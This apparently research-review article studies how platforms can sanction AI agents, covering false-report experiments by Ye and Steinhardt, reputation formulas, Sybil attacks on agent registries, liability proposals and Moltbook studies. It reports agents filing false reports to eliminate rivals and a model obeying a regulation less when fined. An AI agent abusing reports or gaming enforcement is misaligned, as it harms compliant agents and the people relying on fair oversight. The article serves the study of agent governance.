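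Half of the agents in each run are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code. They produced the matching good agents by fine-tuning the same model on sound advice and secure code. They made other agents bad through prompts, which ranged from an order to win at all costs to an explicit hint to get rid of competitors by reporting them.

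### Reports as a weapon

At first, any report was enough to remove the agent it named. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the badly fine-tuned agents filed a much larger share of false reports than their good counterparts, although their training had not covered reports or rivals. As a result, agents that never broke a norm were removed almost as fast as agents that did. One advertiser said it was reporting another because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same fine-tuning.

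In the fishery, the badly fine-tuned agents mostly told the truth, which Ye and Steinhardt think was in their own interest. An advertiser gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, because they all compete for the same votes. But an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone else, so a selfish agent has a reason to report that agent in particular. Violations may also have been easier to spot in the fishery, where every agent sees what all the others caught, whereas advertisers see only the most popular posts. Even with this information, agents ordered to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

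These reports hurt those who comply, as antisocial punishment does among people. Revenge is an unlikely motive, because agents never learned who had reported them.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five enforcement mechanisms, the simplest of which removes every reported agent. Having a small language model check each report first improves on this. This verifier reads the norms, the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason, and the platform removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation. But the platform must then run a check for every report, and an agent whose false report fails can file another in the next round.

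The platform could instead remove anyone whose report fails the check, but then one honest mistake would get an agent banned. Athens had a similar but more lenient rule, which fined prosecutors only if they won less than a fifth of the votes.

The remaining two mechanisms give each agent a reputation as a reporter. If v of its reports have passed the check and f have failed, its reputation is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

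so a newcomer starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and it runs a check only when that score reaches 2/3. A newcomer can trigger a check alone. An agent with a record of false reports needs others to report the same target.

This rule treats valid and false reports symmetrically, so an agent can keep its reputation at 2/3 indefinitely if two in every three of its reports are valid. The escalating rule closes this loophole by making each false report count for more than the last:

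ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

An agent with one valid report and three false ones gets 3/(3 + 1 + 3) = 3/7 under the symmetric rule. Under the escalating rule, its false reports count as 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18, so it gets 3/(3 + 1 + 18) = 3/22.

| Rule | Reputation | Reporters with this record needed to trigger a check | Further valid reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
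| Symmetric | 0.43 | 2 | 5 |
| Escalating | 0.14 | 5 | 35 |

Over 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under the symmetric rule without ending below 2/3, but only 9 under the escalating rule. The escalating rule is also hard on honest agents, since a newcomer whose first report fails drops to 1/3 and needs six valid reports to recover. Neither reputation rule removes an agent for a false report, so the newcomer remains in the game.

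### Which mechanism worked best?

Ye and Steinhardt tested the mechanisms in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of four kinds of bad agent. They plotted the share of offenders removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the course of each run. Their score measures the area under this curve relative to the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

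| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it came first | Settings where it came first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 6 |
| Symmetric reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 4 |
| Escalating reputation | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 11 |

Removing false reporters ranked first most often. It worked best where prompts had encouraged agents to abuse reports, because the abusers' false reports kept exposing them. It also had the worst single result, doing worse than chance among the fine-tuned chatbots. The symmetric rule had the highest single score, among fine-tuned agents in the fishery. The escalating rule would be the best choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it will face, and it needed less checking than the check-first mechanism in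 8 of the 12 settings.

Small differences between these scores mean little. The escalating rule scored 2.76 with fine-tuned advertisers over eight runs, but 3.40 over four runs in a separate test with the same settings.

The results also depend on language models as judges. The model that judged afterwards which agents had broken a norm was lenient. A stronger model found violations by 28% of the chatbot agents that the first had cleared, so some of the "false" reports may have been accurate. The verifier that checked reports during the runs was far smaller, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test it against posts that offenders designed to fool it. They also acknowledge that dividing agents into good and bad is artificial. Most real agents would probably break a norm occasionally, especially a vague one.

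The scores measure which agents were removed, not whether the rest behaved better, so they do not show whether these mechanisms deter agents. The prompts did not tell agents that a false report could get them banned or reduce their influence, and a banned agent has no further chance to improve. The mechanisms work more by filtering agents than by threatening them, which may be an advantage with agents that ignore threats, as Anchor did.

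### What an agent can lose

Removal is a blunt penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes several others, the most direct of which is to take away reward. The review cites a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. This collusion almost disappeared when the researchers subtracted reward from any program that charged more than the market average. The penalty suits programs that are still learning, but not a language-model agent whose weights stay fixed.

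A platform can more easily take away such an agent's access. It can disable the agent's tools, confine it to low-value trades under closer supervision, suspend it for a fixed period, or ban it. It can also lower the agent's public trust score so that other agents choose it less often for valuable work. But the review warns that agents might give up useful cooperation if platforms punish anything that looks like collusion.

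The review suggests paying a bounty to agents that expose collusion, but notes that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the money.

### Copies and new names

A ban or a bad reputation matters only if the agent cannot easily return under a new identity. The review describes a hypothetical developer who replaces a sanctioned "Model A" with "Model A.1", changed by 1%. Under the escalating rule, the agent with three false reports has a reputation of 0.14, while a new identity would start at 2/3. Agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could not return, but on an open platform a single false report would give an agent enough reason to change its identity.

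Lowering the starting reputation would make a new name less attractive, but it would also disadvantage honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (1998), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that this disadvantage is hard to avoid. In their model, many players meet at random, can change identity freely and occasionally make mistakes. No equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have established themselves. An entry fee lets people trust newcomers at once but shuts out anyone who expects to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also describe free pseudonyms that cannot be replaced, so a person can stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new name.

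Someone can also use many identities at the same time, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose the verifier confirms one false report in twenty. A single report has a 5% chance of removing an innocent rival, but 20 reports from 20 new identities have a 64% chance if the verifier's errors are independent. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, since the verifier would read the same posts each time, but giving a different reason in each report could make them less correlated.

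Sybil attacks already seem common where agents rate one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system of public registers on three blockchains that record agents' identities and ratings. More than 170,000 agents registered between late January and mid-May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake identities. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The system forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. On two of the blockchains, over three-quarters of the rated agents had no valid rating left after Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious ratings.

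Most of these registrations were placeholders, and at most 15% on any of the blockchains pointed to a service the agent offered. A busier market might attract more honest reviewers, but it would also make a fake reputation more valuable.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding every agent to a human principal, so that other agents can see when 20 agents filing reports belong to the same person. A platform could then count their reports as one and ban all 20 together. The binding has to cover the model too, because an agent could keep a valid identity while running an altered model, a threat listed in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026).

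No such system covers agents in general. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that even the US government lacked a unified way for its agencies to identify AI agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, and the company that hosts the agent's model uses that content to find the session and the customer's account. The method is designed for models that a company hosts, so it would be little help against someone running a downloaded model at home.

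Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, points out that an agent using a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. He advises businesses to limit the action as well as checking the identity, using safeguards that work whether the customer or an agent is acting, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation and a way to undo the result.

Once a victim can identify the operator, a court can make the operator pay. A company that had to pay for its agent's false reports would have a reason to test for them before deploying the agent, even if it never intended any. But the operator may not be the right party to hold liable. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's main experiment misused reports because of how they were fine-tuned, and a business that rents a model may know nothing about its training. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the most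 important gaps in liability concern the developers of models. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, adds that corporate liability does not cover an agent with no owner.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that holding humans liable would not be enough even if every agent had a known owner. The owner may be bankrupt or abroad. Even a careful owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do, and watching it constantly would remove the benefit of delegating. The paper therefore proposes that the law penalise agents directly, which requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins.

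They explain the difficulty with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister won't deter her. If the twins share a goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, one can take the punishment while the other carries on. Copies of an agent working towards the same goal are like the twins who share a goal, so banning one copy achieves little. Banning every agent built on the same model would go too far, because many of them would be working for other people on unrelated tasks.

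Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, and could act only with a digital certificate, so that a court could trace each action to the company and its owners. Agents that wanted to keep the company's resources would have a reason to share the certificate only with agents that had the same goals, and to avoid conduct that led to damages. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to lose their resources and disappear.

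The proposal gives a court assets to take, which software alone may not have. It also assumes that agents respond sensibly to the prospect of losing those assets. Gemini 3 Flash gives reason to doubt this, because in the role of Penny it obeyed a regulation less often with a small fine than with none. Owners could also keep so little money in an A-corp that it would lose almost nothing if it had to pay damages. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money or carry insurance, as many countries require drivers to do.

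## What agents do on a social network of their own

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents' payoffs, their neighbours or both. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, lets researchers watch agents that nobody set up for a study. It resembles Reddit. Agents post in communities on particular topics, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People are only supposed to read.

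Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain that the program wakes the agent at set intervals, about every four hours at first and every half hour from 5 February. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents earn nothing by taking part.

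Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reported in March that Meta had bought the site and was bringing its founders into its AI research division. Moltbook is still open, and in June it claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, 207,000 of them verified by a human owner. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a public archive of the site, with a median of about 20,000 posts a day in March and April. About 64% of the archived posts concern cryptocurrency. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which end on 9 March, 93% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times had stopped doing so by the last two days.

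### How much of it do people direct?

If an owner tells an agent to complain about spam, the disapproval comes from the owner. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tries to identify such cases from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular ones. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as influenced by people. The rest were unclear.

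These percentages are less informative than they look because the interval between checks changed partway through Li's 14 days of data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for eight days and then exactly every half hour for five would score about 1.2, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, but they took it as a sign of automation because many of these agents acted several times a minute.

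Li's other evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

Li makes a better case about the posts that made Moltbook famous, in which agents seemed to found a religion or declare hostility to humanity. None of the six phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. For ordinary posts and complaints, nobody has reliably estimated what share people direct. A security flaw in the first days also let anyone post as any agent.

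### Do agents disapprove of the same things?

In the appropriateness framework, conduct is normative if a widespread convention of sanctioning encourages or discourages it. For Moltbook to have a norm against spam in this sense, agents would have to disapprove of spam fairly consistently, and do so because they were following precedent. Their disapproval would also have to make spam less likely, or it would not work as a sanction.

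Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for disapproval of risky instructions in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They labelled a post "action-inducing" if it contained at least one term such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. Cautionary phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" and "don't do this" were more common in replies to action-inducing posts than in replies to other posts.

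Counting words makes the method easy to check, but it ignores what the words mean in context. A post advising agents that they "must" inspect code before running it counts as action-inducing. If another agent replies that unknown code is risky, the reply counts as enforcing a norm, although it agrees with the post. Some of the difference could therefore come from agents discussing security together. The comments are also an incomplete sample. In a later release of the archive that Manik and Wang used, only 24% of the posts listed as having comments included any of them.

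Manik and Wang acknowledge that they could not see whether any agent carried out an instruction, because the forum records only what agents write. To learn whether a warning worked, they would have had to check what agents did on their owners' computers, comparing those that read only the instruction with those that also read a warning.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a clearer offence. In February, agents flooded the site with messages in a token-trading protocol called mbc-20. Every message contained the same snippet of code, so a text search could find them all. There were 356,389 on 9 February alone, 96% of that day's posts in the dataset. Feng and colleagues counted a protocol message as a violation if it appeared in a community whose description did not mention cryptocurrency or token trading. They then searched those communities for posts that discussed the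 protocol in ordinary language and sorted them into complaints and neutral remarks.

| Communities not about cryptocurrency | Total | Discussed the protocol | Complained about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol messages appeared there | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| No protocol messages appeared there | 113 | 60 | 30 |

Feng and colleagues report that agents complained in 21 of 30 affected communities and 30 of 60 unaffected ones. These totals exclude communities where nobody mentioned the protocol. When those communities are included, agents complained in 21 of 47 affected communities (45%) and in 27% of unaffected ones. Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints in unaffected communities as enforcement across community boundaries. But one agent complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the protocol's code), so some of these agents may just have objected to what they saw in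 their own feeds.

These complaints are the best evidence that agents on Moltbook disapprove of the same thing in many places, but there were only 305, compared with about 600,000 protocol messages across the site. They were also separate posts, closer to gossip than to telling off an offender. Gossip can still be a sanction if other agents learn from it, but a program that only posts tokens would not read it.

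Downvoting a post is easier than writing a complaint, but agents almost never did it. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and about 3.2 million upvotes, so downvotes were about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the site has the form of a social network without the function, and they report no evidence of agents enforcing community norms. The complaints about mbc-20 make that conclusion slightly too strong, but agents rarely expressed disapproval, and most bad conduct drew none.

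### Are they following precedent?

Feng and colleagues also looked for norms in the posts themselves. They took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, grouped each community's posts by similarity, and gave a language model the ten most typical posts from each group. In 130 of these communities, the model classified at least one group as showing a clear norm.

The model accepted some groups made up of protocol messages. A script that posts the same line of code thousands of times produces a clear pattern, even if nobody disapproves of posts that depart from it. Feng and colleagues used the code snippet to check the model's judgements, and the model recognised protocol messages accurately, which shows that it can identify a recurring template. The templates may be conventions if agents copied them from one another, but they are not norms unless agents also sanction departures from them.

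Nobody has shown that the complaints follow precedents set on Moltbook. An agent might object to spam because it has read other agents' objections, or because its model learned from human forums that people object to spam. In the framework, the second explanation could still involve precedent, stored in the model's weights, but the agents would then be carrying on a human convention rather than their own. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that activity on Moltbook has statistical patterns similar to those of human groups, but agents imitating human forums might also produce these patterns.

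A researcher could separate the explanations by hiding earlier complaints from some agents and seeing whether they complained less. An arbitrary rule that arose on Moltbook would make a better test than spam, because the models could not have learned it from people. What agents remember also matters. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have no persistent memory across sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory. An agent without persistent memory could follow only the precedents in its weights, its instructions or the feed in front of it.

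### Does criticism change what agents do?

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after one agent challenged another. They searched for replies with phrases such as "source?" or "that's wrong" in five Moltbook communities and five Reddit communities on similar topics. Most of the Reddit comments were from before language models were common.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
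|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges that received any reply | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author came back | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| Challenges that led to a full public correction | 0.4% | 34.4% |

An episode counted as a full correction if the author returned, the exchange continued for at least two comments, and a language model judged that the author had addressed the objection. Four of the 1,005 episodes on Moltbook met all three criteria.

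The search for challenges was less accurate on Moltbook, where only 22% of the replies it found were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. If every full correction followed a real challenge, the rates of full correction would still differ widely, at about 2% on Moltbook and 52% on Reddit. Moltbook's youth doesn't fully explain the gap, because the pattern held when Zhang and colleagues used only each Reddit community's first six months.

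A laboratory test suggests that the agents could have responded better to challenges. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models a challenge to something they had supposedly posted, and varied whether the models could see the text of the challenge. All four were more likely to clarify, apologise or otherwise try to repair the problem when they could see it. GPT-5.4 did so in 40.9% of cases when it could see the challenge and 7.8% when it could not. A comment of the same length that did not challenge anything had no such effect. On Moltbook, however, the checklist did not include looking for replies to one's own posts until about 1 March.

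An agent might still reply "you're right" and post the same claim the next day. In their study of socialisation, Li and colleagues came closer to measuring later conduct. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and, within each group, compared the three posts with the highest net votes to the three with the lowest. If agents learned from votes, their next ten posts should have resembled the popular ones more and the unpopular ones less. The changes in resemblance were centred on zero and looked almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either.

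This is good evidence that upvotes did not steer what agents wrote about, but weaker evidence about whether disapproval did. More than 99% of posts received no downvotes, so the "unpopular" posts were mostly ones that other agents had ignored. The measure also compares overall content and style, so it might miss a small change, such as an agent no longer adding a link to its posts after a complaint.

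Feng and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that agents respond strongly to rewards, because many agents made more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one. But this could happen even if agents ignored votes. If upvotes were easier to get in the site's busy first days, agents' most popular posts would tend to come early, and most of their other posts would come later. Feng and colleagues also found that agents' posts matched their stated interests less after a popular post, but the match was declining over time anyway.

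### Limits and instructions from the platform

Moltbook's operators had more obvious effects than the agents' peers did. Li reports that four accounts once produced about 32% of all comments, and that this kind of coordinated activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. The drop is a documented success for centralised enforcement, but it isn't evidence that any agent learned from the intervention.

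Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to compare behaviour before and after six changes. They conclude that hard limits work but soft guidance does not. On 8 February, for example, the site limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell by 88%. But new agents still averaged 3.6 posts that day, above the limit. Comments across the site also collapsed within days, so the limit may not have caused the whole drop.

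Some of the changes they count as hard limits were sentences in the agents' instructions. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, and the number of posts there doing so fell by 83%. Their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because posts overall were falling too. By the end of the month, after the site had relaxed its rules on following other agents and introduced a puzzle to verify posts, that share had risen to 53%.

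The checklist was redesigned around 1 March to make replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority. In the four days of data after the change, agents took part in 12.7% of their own threads, compared with 13.1% before. If agents had ignored criticism only because they never looked for it, more of them should have returned to their threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the change needed more time. However, the same checklist included an instruction not to post just because it had been a while, and the number of posts fell by almost half over the same period.
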